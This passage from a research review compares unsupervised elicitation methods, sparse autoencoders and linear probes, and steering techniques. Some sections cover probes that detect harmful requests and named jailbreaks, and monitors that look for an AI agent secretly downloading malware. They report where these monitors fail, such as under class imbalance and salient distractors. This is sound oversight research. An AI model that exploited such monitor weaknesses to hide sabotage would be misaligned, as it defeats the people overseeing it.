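4. Accept the change if U(D) rises. If it falls by Δ, accept the change anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls ever more slowly as the search goes on.

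Steps 2 to 4 then repeat an average of two to four times per claim. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. The finished labels serve as examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task.

### Results with and without human labels

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 models and about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples per dataset. The datasets cover solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and pairs of assistant replies (Alpaca). In a fourth task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written.

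| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author's gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels (Alpaca: one annotator's) | 78.1 | 92.0 | 65.5 | 80.5 |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| CCS probe | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | – |

ICM came within about a percentage point of training on correct labels on three tasks. On Alpaca, where the test answers were the majority view of four people, ICM predicted that majority better than training on single annotators' labels did. Human annotators got only 60% on the gender task, so ICM's higher score there is a small example of a model outperforming its potential supervisors. Wen and colleagues write that the results looked "too good to be true", so they deleted the correct labels from the data and ran the method again. One of them also replicated it with separate code.

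They also used the approach to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies without human input, trained a reward model (a model that scores replies) on these labels, and then trained the assistant to score well. Another reward model, from Anthropic's production system, gave it similar scores on average to an assistant trained on production-grade human labels. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Anthropic had announced a stronger result for an earlier version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which both the reward model and the assistant beat their human-supervised counterparts.

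The Claude experiment, however, used a different algorithm, because the original was too slow and required all the examples to fit into one prompt. The model first labelled every example once. The researchers then split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part, relabelled the part left out, and resolved contradictions in favour of the most confident prediction. This procedure did not maximize a score or use annealing. The most impressive result for ICM therefore came from repeated relabelling with a consistency rule, which is close to the simple baseline that later matched it.

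Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They supposed that someone prefers poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the prompt pointed to the sun and mentioning it has little to do with how the model judges poems. ICM can find only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning ones it readily applies to the data. This is a problem for safety if the truth is less salient than something else, such as what people would like to hear.

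### Taking the algorithm apart

Wen and colleagues considered mutual predictability the most important part of ICM. When they removed the consistency rules, the best results were often as good, but the search was more likely to end up giving every claim the same label. They separately tested whether the models were simply robust to label noise by comparing ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random. Prompts with the random errors did substantially worse.

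That experiment compared ICM with scattered errors, but not with a cheaper way of producing labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), supplied the missing comparison. One of them, Fabien Roger, had also worked on the original paper. They listed five ingredients that might explain its results:

- examples in the prompt, even with random labels;
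- bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the examples for the next;
- bootstrapping only from the most confident predictions;
- making the labels logically consistent;
- searching for mutually predictable labels.

They built simple methods from the first four and left out the search. They used the same datasets as Wen and colleagues, with Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the rest. Their bootstrapping took two rounds. The model first labelled some claims without examples. They then put eight of these predictions, half "True" and half "False", into prompts for labelling new claims, and put up to 128 of the new labels into the final prompts.

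Each score below is the share of a performance gap that the method recovered. For prompting, the gap is between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. For fine-tuning, it is between the model before and after fine-tuning on correct labels. The ranges show how scores vary across datasets.

| Method | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
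| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Choosing only confident predictions added little after the first round. Making the model's first guesses consistent helped a lot, and fine-tuning on them nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, though not for TruthfulQA.

Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, so any improvement from them must come from the rest of the prompt. A base model continues text of any kind, and the examples show it what the task is and that the next word should be "True" or "False". On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within a point of what correct examples achieved, which suggests that the model could already compare replies and only needed to recognize the task. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy by about ten points to 61%, but correct labels raised it to 68%, so the labels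 themselves also mattered. On the gender task, the model did considerably worse with random labels than with no examples, but one round of bootstrapping was enough to match correct labels.

This can be reconciled with the earlier finding that scattered errors hurt. Wen and colleagues filled the prompt with as many examples as would fit, 160 for Alpaca, whereas the random-label prompts in the table had two. Two random labels mostly show the model the format, but a long list with some wrong labels probably gives it an inconsistent pattern to imitate.

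### Weaknesses on both sides

Shrivastava and colleagues could not get the original algorithm to work reliably. They used the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, but the accuracy of its labels for Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 claims. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would require correct labels, which the method is not supposed to need.

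The algorithm also takes a lot of compute. Scoring one proposed label requires the model to recompute the probability of every label already in the set. With n claims, this takes at least n²/2 runs of the model, or about 33,000 for 256 claims and 500,000 for 1,000. Labelling 256 claims with the 70B model took hours on four high-end GPUs, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Because the reruns failed, Shrivastava and colleagues had to compare their baselines with ICM's published scores, which came from a worse prompt. That prompt ended with a space, which in Llama's training text usually comes before a number, so the model mostly predicted digits instead of "True" or "False". Removing the space helped a little when the prompt had no examples and more when it had random ones. ICM might have scored higher with the corrected prompt, so the comparison can't establish that bootstrapping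 is as accurate as ICM. The percentages of the gap recovered aren't affected, because both ends of the gap were measured with the new prompts.

The scores on TruthfulQA are too high for every method that enforces consistency, because the consistency rule used the correct labels. It required two answers to a question to get the same label if, and only if, their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the rule forces "London", "Rome" and "Moscow" to be all true or all false. A model that recognizes one of these as wrong then labels the other two correctly without having to judge them.

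When Shrivastava and colleagues used all of the roughly 30,000 labelled examples in GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about ten points, but the unsupervised baselines mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55%. Correct labels probably teach the model something new at 30,000 examples, whereas at 2,000 they seem mainly to bring out what it can already do, which random labels can partly do as well. Nobody has tested ICM with 30,000 examples.

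### Does bootstrapping already contain the principle?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theoretical reply. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log-probability of the whole set, computed by predicting each answer from the ones before it:

coherence = Σₙ log₂ p(answer n | answers 1 to n−1).

A simple form of bootstrapping adds each new answer to the prompt for the next, which samples sets of answers approximately in proportion to their joint probability. ICM's predictability score instead conditions each answer on all the others, including later ones, which is why it takes so much compute. On this account, both methods pursue coherence, so the tie between them is not evidence against coherence as a principle.

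That defence is fair, but it makes the elaborate search harder to justify. The theory doesn't establish that coherence is the best guide either. Qiu and colleagues prove that using a good pretrained model to measure coherence maximizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, but they note that another method could do better in typical cases. They haven't compared coherence maximization with other forms of regularization.

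Their experiments also suggest that pushing coherence too far can reduce accuracy. They repeatedly resampled a small model's answers to maths problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds, but accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 46%. Picking the best of 40 noisy rounds exaggerates the decline. However, in preliminary runs they also saw answers collapse into coherent but inaccurate sets, much as ICM's labels for Alpaca had.

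Other groups have had more success with ICM. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used it to label everyday moral judgments and got at least 81% accuracy with each of four models, matching or beating fine-tuning on human labels. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used it to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as people in a given country or supporters of a political party. On two opinion surveys, prompts with ICM's labels matched prompts with correct ones (71.7% against 71.2%, and 81.9% against 81.0%). The second paper ran the search from several random starting points and kept the highest-scoring result, which may have prevented collapses.

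Mahbub and colleagues also repeated the test with equally accurate but less coherent labels, which did about eight points worse on both surveys. This is good evidence that coherence matters. But neither group tried bootstrapping or random labels, and bootstrapped labels may be just as coherent, so the result doesn't strengthen the case for the search itself.

ICM's score may also show where human labels are most needed. ICM did poorly on Nigerian opinions, and Mahbub and colleagues obtained correct answers to four questions on which its labels were least certain. This raised accuracy by more than 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the questions at random. The gains were smaller for the other two countries they tried.

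Shrivastava and colleagues tested a probe based on the idea behind ICM. It looks for a set of labels where a linear classifier trained on some of them can predict the rest. The probe did about as well as CCS and was often close to a supervised probe. In hindsight, they didn't find this surprising, because labels are easy for a linear classifier to predict when the activations form two widely separated groups, and the confidence term in CCS also favours that separation.

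### Harder tests

Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that nearly matching a few thousand correct labels on datasets like these "is not a very high bar". Several of them then built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They compared CCS, PCA, random probes, prompts with random labels and bootstrapping. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on an easy task with reliable labels in the hope that the result carries over to harder tasks. For this they trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They left out ICM because of the compute it requires and used bootstrapping instead.

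They first tested how the methods handle a feature more salient than truth. When they added a professor's opinion, right or wrong at random, to GSM8K problems, most methods lost over ten points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points with unusual punctuation and less than two with a change of tense. Cluster normalization, Laurito and colleagues' fix for CCS, didn't noticeably help when the professor's opinion was added.

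The methods did worse with more natural distractions. On LIAR, a collection of political statements, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but the answers from nearly every method matched whether the statement was left-wing better than whether it was correct. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA components. On a set of online comments, every method except bootstrapping tended to pick out toxic comments when asked to find sexually explicit ones.

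The second challenge was unbalanced data. Someone looking for rare sabotage by an AI system will have mostly harmless examples and won't know which ones are harmful. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands from an AI agent doing its assigned job, in some cases while also downloading malware. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that trained on them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with the 70B model, but only 0.67 with the 8B model. Scores were already low with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences, so imbalance wasn't the only difficulty. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the blog version of the paper, attributes those low scores to salient features such as answer length.

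On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct. This was expected, because subtracting the averages should then remove information about truth along with information about the last word. The same reasoning applies when every solution is wrong, but both methods then did at least as well as with balanced data, and it is unclear why.

For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give the opinions intermediate scores. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but none was much more confident about maths than about politics. On a measure where 50% means equal confidence and 100% is ideal, every method without access to the correct labels scored below 60%. Bootstrapping treated all the politically liberal answers as correct, and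 CCS partly learned to tell maths from politics.

These results give qualified support to the suspicion that the earlier benchmarks were too easy. GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca separated ICM from CCS by 10 to 28 points, although the leak on TruthfulQA inflated the largest difference. They couldn't separate ICM from bootstrapping. The harder tests don't favour principled methods over simple ones either, because a different method held up best on each dataset.

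### Two attempts at a remedy

Canavan and colleagues had hoped that ensembles would help, since truth might be among the salient features even when it isn't the most salient. They combined 128 or 256 random probes or PCA components, reversing any that disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. In another version, they gave the most weight to the probes that did best on the easy labelled task. They also hoped that combining unsupervised and supervised training would help, for example by adding the CCS loss on the hard task to an ordinary supervised loss on the easy one. The unlabelled data would show which features are salient, and the labels would rule out the wrong ones.

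Both ideas sometimes improved results, but not reliably. PCA ensembles avoided the political distraction on LIAR, for example, but not the toxic comments. Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, and they acknowledge that mixing school maths with politics is artificial. They also stress that such failures would go unnoticed in practice. A company using one of these methods to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice would have no correct labels to check the results against, and might discover the problem only after serious harm.

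## Sparse autoencoders and linear probes as detectors of concepts

Contrast-consistent search and internal coherence maximization look for one concept at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which also train without labels, are more ambitious. A researcher trains an SAE on a model's activations, hoping to get a dictionary of all the concepts the model uses, and then looks up the relevant one. If the dictionary were good enough, a researcher who wanted to detect harmful requests, for example, would need only enough labelled data to find the right entry.

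### More concepts than dimensions

If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a model with 4,096 numbers per token could represent at most 4,096 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more by letting the directions overlap slightly. This can work because only a few concepts apply to any one piece of text. Korznikov and colleagues write an activation vector **h** as

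**h** = a₁**f**₁ + a₂**f**₂ + … + a_m**f**_m,

where **f**_j is the direction of concept j and a_j is its strength. The number of concepts m is much larger than the number of dimensions, but nearly all the strengths are zero.

An SAE tries to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone. Its encoder computes a value for each of m features,

**z** = ReLU(W_enc **h** + **b**_enc),

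where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as **ĥ** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec, and each column of W_dec is one learned direction. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest features for each input.

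Suppose a model represents three concepts in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the encoder scores each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. If only the first concept is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the scores are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. If the first two concepts are both active with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.74) and the scores are about 1, 1 and −2. The encoder still picks the right concepts but recovers only half of each one's strength. Overlapping directions cause little error as long as few concepts are active together.

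The sparse autoencoder's loss has no term for concepts. The argument for using it is that if activations are sparse sums of concept directions, those directions should be the best way to reconstruct the activations from a few components.

The same theory gives a reason to expect linear probes to struggle. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a model can store concepts linearly without a linear method being able to read them all back. They calculate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover 100 active concepts out of a million, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical model has enough dimensions for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one. These figures are rough because the calculation sets the unknown constants in both formulas to one.

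Researchers also predicted that a probe limited to a few SAE features would generalize better out of distribution than an ordinary linear probe, though it might do slightly worse on familiar data. An ordinary linear probe is "dense", meaning that it can give weight to every dimension, so it can add up many faint differences between the two classes that have nothing to do with the concept. The limited probe would have to rely on the most relevant features, such as danger or violence, so it should ignore these spurious cues.

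### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this prediction. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts in which the user asks for something harmful. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. Others quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The out-of-distribution set used sources, jailbreaks and innocent tasks that differed from those in the training set.

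| | Training and validation | Out of distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only look toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | four, including role play and a machine-generated suffix | two others, "evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Innocent tasks | count the words; ignore this item in a list | repeat in capitals; list synonyms |

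The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. A probe on about 20 features could fit the training set and classify new prompts from the same sources, but did distinctly worse out of distribution. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Smith and colleagues suspected that DeepMind's published SAEs for the chat model were poorly suited to the task, because DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real conversations closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did no better.

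The limit on the number of features was only part of the problem. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which let the probes use every dimension again. These probes scored less than 0.003 below probes on the original activations on familiar data, but 0.048 below them out of distribution, or 0.039 with a chat-tuned SAE. The SAEs had apparently discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts.

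The dense probe scored 0.999, so the SAE probes could hardly improve on it. The test also found no sign that the dense probe relied on spurious cues, but the team had already used the SAEs to help remove some of them. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so an SAE feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two training sources. Without this clean-up, the dense probe might have learned to rely on question marks too.

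### The model's concepts or ours

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Spurious cues may also have their own SAE features, in which case using only a few features does not protect against them. In hindsight, the team was unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a dense probe.

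Samuel Marks pressed this last point in a discussion of the results, arguing that the experiment tested a claim about classifiers, not SAEs: that they generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, replied that he would have been content if the SAE probes had been slightly worse. He took the large gap as evidence that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts, either because they were poor or because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts.

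A commenter on the post defended the second possibility. The model might use a concept of "schmarmful intent", which correlates 0.98 with harmful intent as people define it. An SAE that found this concept would be describing the model correctly and would still lose to a probe trained on human labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, which would better test whether SAEs find the model's concepts. But someone monitoring a model for harmful requests needs the human concept, and the dense probe found a direction for it that worked on new sources and new jailbreaks.

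The team stopped prioritizing fundamental SAE research but kept SAEs as one tool among others. This experiment alone wouldn't have led it to do so. Other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than baselines at other probing tasks, removing knowledge from models and steering, and the few clear successes tended to be in narrow or contrived settings.

### Adding SAEs to a toolkit

Two members of the DeepMind team also worked on a much broader test, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 113 yes-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained logistic regression on them. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

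They wanted to know how much a researcher with good standard tools would gain by adding SAEs. The toolkit had five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test data. They then added SAE probes to the toolkit and repeated the procedure. This avoids the common mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test set.

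With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations. They thought SAEs would help in harder conditions, where choosing from a small set of meaningful features might make up for the lost information.

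| Condition | What they changed | Comparison | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | toolkit with and without SAEs | no gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | toolkit with and without SAEs | no gain |
| Wrong labels | up to half the training labels flipped | SAE probe and logistic regression | no gain |
| Shifted inputs | eight datasets with changes such as translation or altered names | SAE probe and logistic regression | SAE probe worse |

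The last two conditions required comparing the methods directly, because validation data with wrong labels or unshifted inputs would not reliably show which method to choose.

One of the shifted datasets shows that a feature can seem to detect a concept and still fail when the language changes. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a single SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on their French translations. The feature responded to the English phrase but not to the French one, so it detected particular English words more than the concept of a living room.

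Marks had said that a fairer test of interpretability would let people choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of them. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of the shifted datasets, with language models in place of people. One model described the top eight features, and another ranked them by relevance and marked down any that looked spurious. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it, so spurious features were only a small part of the problem. Three datasets are too few to rule the approach out, particularly as some of the automatic descriptions in the study were wrong. For example, a feature that detected Italian places was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

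### An advantage that disappeared

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. With the Anthropic approach, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%.

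The SAE probes could now use the whole prompt, while the baselines still used only its end. The Anthropic researchers had given their baseline the highest value of each activation dimension across the tokens, but a single dimension usually has no meaning by itself, and pooling this way works poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe with two vectors, **q** and **v**. For a token with activation **h**, the product **q**·**h** determines the token's weight, and the probe's output is the weighted average of **v**·**h** over all the tokens. When this probe was added to the baselines, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

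In a blog post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had worked hard enough on the baseline, even though they "really wanted SAEs to win". They also compared eight SAE designs published over about a year. Newer designs were better at reconstruction, but any improvement in probing was too small to be statistically significant.

Some positive classification results remain. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 survey of 138 studies, discusses work by Gallifant and colleagues (2025) in which SAE classifiers beat last-token baselines. The survey doesn't attribute the disagreement with Kantamneni and colleagues to pooling alone, because both studies examined pooling. The studies also differed in data, feature selection and classifiers, and nobody has varied these one at a time. A win over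 a last-token baseline is still weak evidence, because a stronger baseline removed more than half of such wins in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

### Tests with known features

In a real model, nobody knows the true features, so a poor result could be due to the human labels. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by making artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each example, as the superposition hypothesis describes. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active per example.

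In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally suggest that an SAE is reasonably good. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

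TopK's success shows that the goal isn't hopeless, but the method may depend on knowing how many features are active. Researchers working with a real model have to guess that number when they set K. The survey describes another artificial experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when K rose from 20 to 50.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, compares SAEs with linear probes on artificial data. It scores them by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the positives and raises few false alarms. Logistic regression averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. The target features are the ones that generated the data, so the "schmarmful intent" defence doesn't apply. However, the probes had the advantage of two million perfectly labelled activations, which no one has for a real model.

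### Random features as a baseline

Korznikov and colleagues built partly random SAEs that nearly matched fully trained ones on real models. Some had a decoder or an encoder frozen at its random starting values. Others had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

At one sparsity level, an SAE with a completely frozen decoder scored 0.70 on detecting a concept from a single feature, the same as the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since a few of its 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance. The probing studies will find those few because they use labels to choose the best feature.

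Random features did less well on the other measures than the headline comparison suggests. The near tie on causal editing, 0.73 against 0.72, involved the soft-frozen version. With a completely frozen decoder, the score was 0.57–0.62. Explained variance was 0.85 for one fully trained design, 0.79 for its soft-frozen version and about 0.6 for the two frozen ones. A soft-frozen direction also isn't fully random. It can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature that was at right angles to its starting point, so the soft-frozen SAEs could have learned a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

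Explained variance can also mislead when a few extremely large activations put almost all the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models with this property in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In Qwen 2.5 7B, that direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructs it nearly perfectly can miss a third of the remaining variance and still explain 99.96% of the total.

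Many different sets of features can add up to this one direction, so separate training runs also find different sets. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

### Replies that blame the SAEs

Delisle and Tan fixed this fault by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But in Gemma 2 9B, the main model in both probing studies, the dominant direction was the weakest of the ten models they examined, and 92% of the top features reappeared without the correction. The fault is therefore unlikely to explain why SAEs underperformed in those studies.

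Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, blame training an SAE on only one layer. The information that matters for predicting the next token may be in an early layer for one token and a late layer for another. For each token and layer, their method estimates how much zeroing the activations would lower the probability of the next token. It then trains a single SAE on activations from each token's highest-scoring layer. In a small Llama model, replacing the original activations with this SAE's reconstructions lowered the prediction error by 0.20, while reconstructions from a standard TopK SAE raised it by 0.10.

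That improvement may be partly artificial, since the method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, even during evaluation. Zeng and colleagues compared their method with other SAEs and similar dictionaries, but not with linear probes. The single-layer explanation also doesn't fit the probing results very well, because the dense probes detected the concepts using the same single layer as the SAEs. However, Kantamneni and colleagues chose that layer because the baselines worked best on it, which may have given the baselines a small advantage.

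Barin-Pacela and colleagues make the strongest case that the theory is sound and the training is at fault. They tested probes on new combinations of familiar concepts. If concept 1 always appears with concept 2 during training, a probe for concept 1 can learn to detect concept 2 instead, and it will then fail when concept 1 appears with concept 3. SAE features should have protected against this kind of spurious cue.

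They replaced the SAE's encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination of directions separately for each activation. This method reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations when given the true directions, even with 10,000 concepts. It did hardly better than the SAE when given the SAE's directions, so the main problem was the directions. A classical method of learning the directions reached 92% accuracy with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but did worse than the probe with more concepts.

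On Gemma 2 2B, the classical method averaged 95.79% over eight text classification datasets, compared with 95.62% for linear probes and 94.63% for a TopK SAE. A sparse method can therefore beat a dense probe on a real model, though the margin here was only 0.17 points. These datasets tested the methods on familiar data, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text. The large advantage on new combinations has so far appeared only in artificial data with far fewer concepts than a language model presumably has.

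### Unknown concepts and faulty data

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that SAEs tend to lose to simple baselines when the researcher can name the concept in advance. They argue that SAEs are useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept, because an SAE provides a long list of candidates.

Movva and colleagues used such a list to study why some news headlines attract more clicks than others. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. This gave more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. An imperfect feature does less damage here than in a detector, because a researcher can take the concept it suggests,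 such as protest, label the headlines for that concept, and check the hypothesis without using the SAE again. In another study, the same approach showed that people's ratings of AI responses sometimes favoured toxic ones, which matters to anyone training a model on those ratings.

Finding faulty data is a similar task, and SAEs have done well at it, as with the question marks in DeepMind's prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed an SAE feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled for grammar. Many of the sentences it picked out were labelled grammatical but plainly weren't. The researchers had three language models classify 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels. In a dataset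 of human and AI writing, another feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 by responding to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

Simple baselines could find these problems too. Logistic regression also picked out the ungrammatical sentences in CoLA. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the human-or-AI probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Marks similarly noted that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in an exercise on uncovering a model's hidden objective. He mostly agreed with another participant in the discussion, who thought SAEs could still help generate hypotheses but was unsure whether they did so better than other techniques, particularly ones that need only limited access to a model.

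The survey's advice is to start with a well-tuned supervised probe if the target is known. An SAE is more attractive when researchers can reuse its features for many questions, or when they want to discover concepts they haven't specified. Kantamneni and Engels found SAEs considerably easier to use for inspecting data, partly because Neuronpedia, a public website, already described the features. They also expected their baseline to miss a spurious cue that was only the second or third most important difference between two classes, since a probe combines everything into one score. They suggested testing this with a benchmark that requires a lot of interpretability work in a short time.

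## Sparse autoencoders, mean differences and prompts as ways to steer a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that detects a concept less well than a linear probe might still provide a good direction for steering a model towards that concept. Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. If steering worked well, a researcher could change a model's behaviour without retraining it or relying on it to follow an instruction.

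### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

To steer with difference in means, a researcher computes the direction **w** from responses that express the concept and responses that don't, then scales it to length one. While the model writes new text, the researcher replaces the activation **h** at every token with **h** + α**w**, and the later layers then run on the changed activation.

The number α sets the strength. If **h** = (1, 3), **w** = (1, 0) and α = 4, the new activation is (5, 3).

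Clamping sets one SAE feature to a chosen value c. Because the SAE's reconstruction **ĥ** is imperfect, the researcher stores the error **h** − **ĥ**, changes the feature from its current value z_f to c, decodes again and adds the error back. Everything else cancels, which leaves

**h**_new = **h** + (c − z_f)**d**_f,

where **d**_f is the feature's decoder direction. With c = 4, clamping adds 3 units at a token where the feature already has strength 1, and 4 units where it is inactive. A researcher can also skip the clamping and add a fixed amount of **d**_f at every token, as with difference in means.

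### The AxBench benchmark

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with fine-tuning and prompting. It used two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts for each layer. Every concept was Neuronpedia's description of a feature in one of DeepMind's published SAEs. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that expressed it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary ones. The supervised methods learned from these examples, while the SAE method used the feature that the concept described.

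In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions at 14 different strengths. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction and whether it was fluent. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to pick the best strength for each concept and the other five to score it. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

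score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency),

or zero if any rating is zero.

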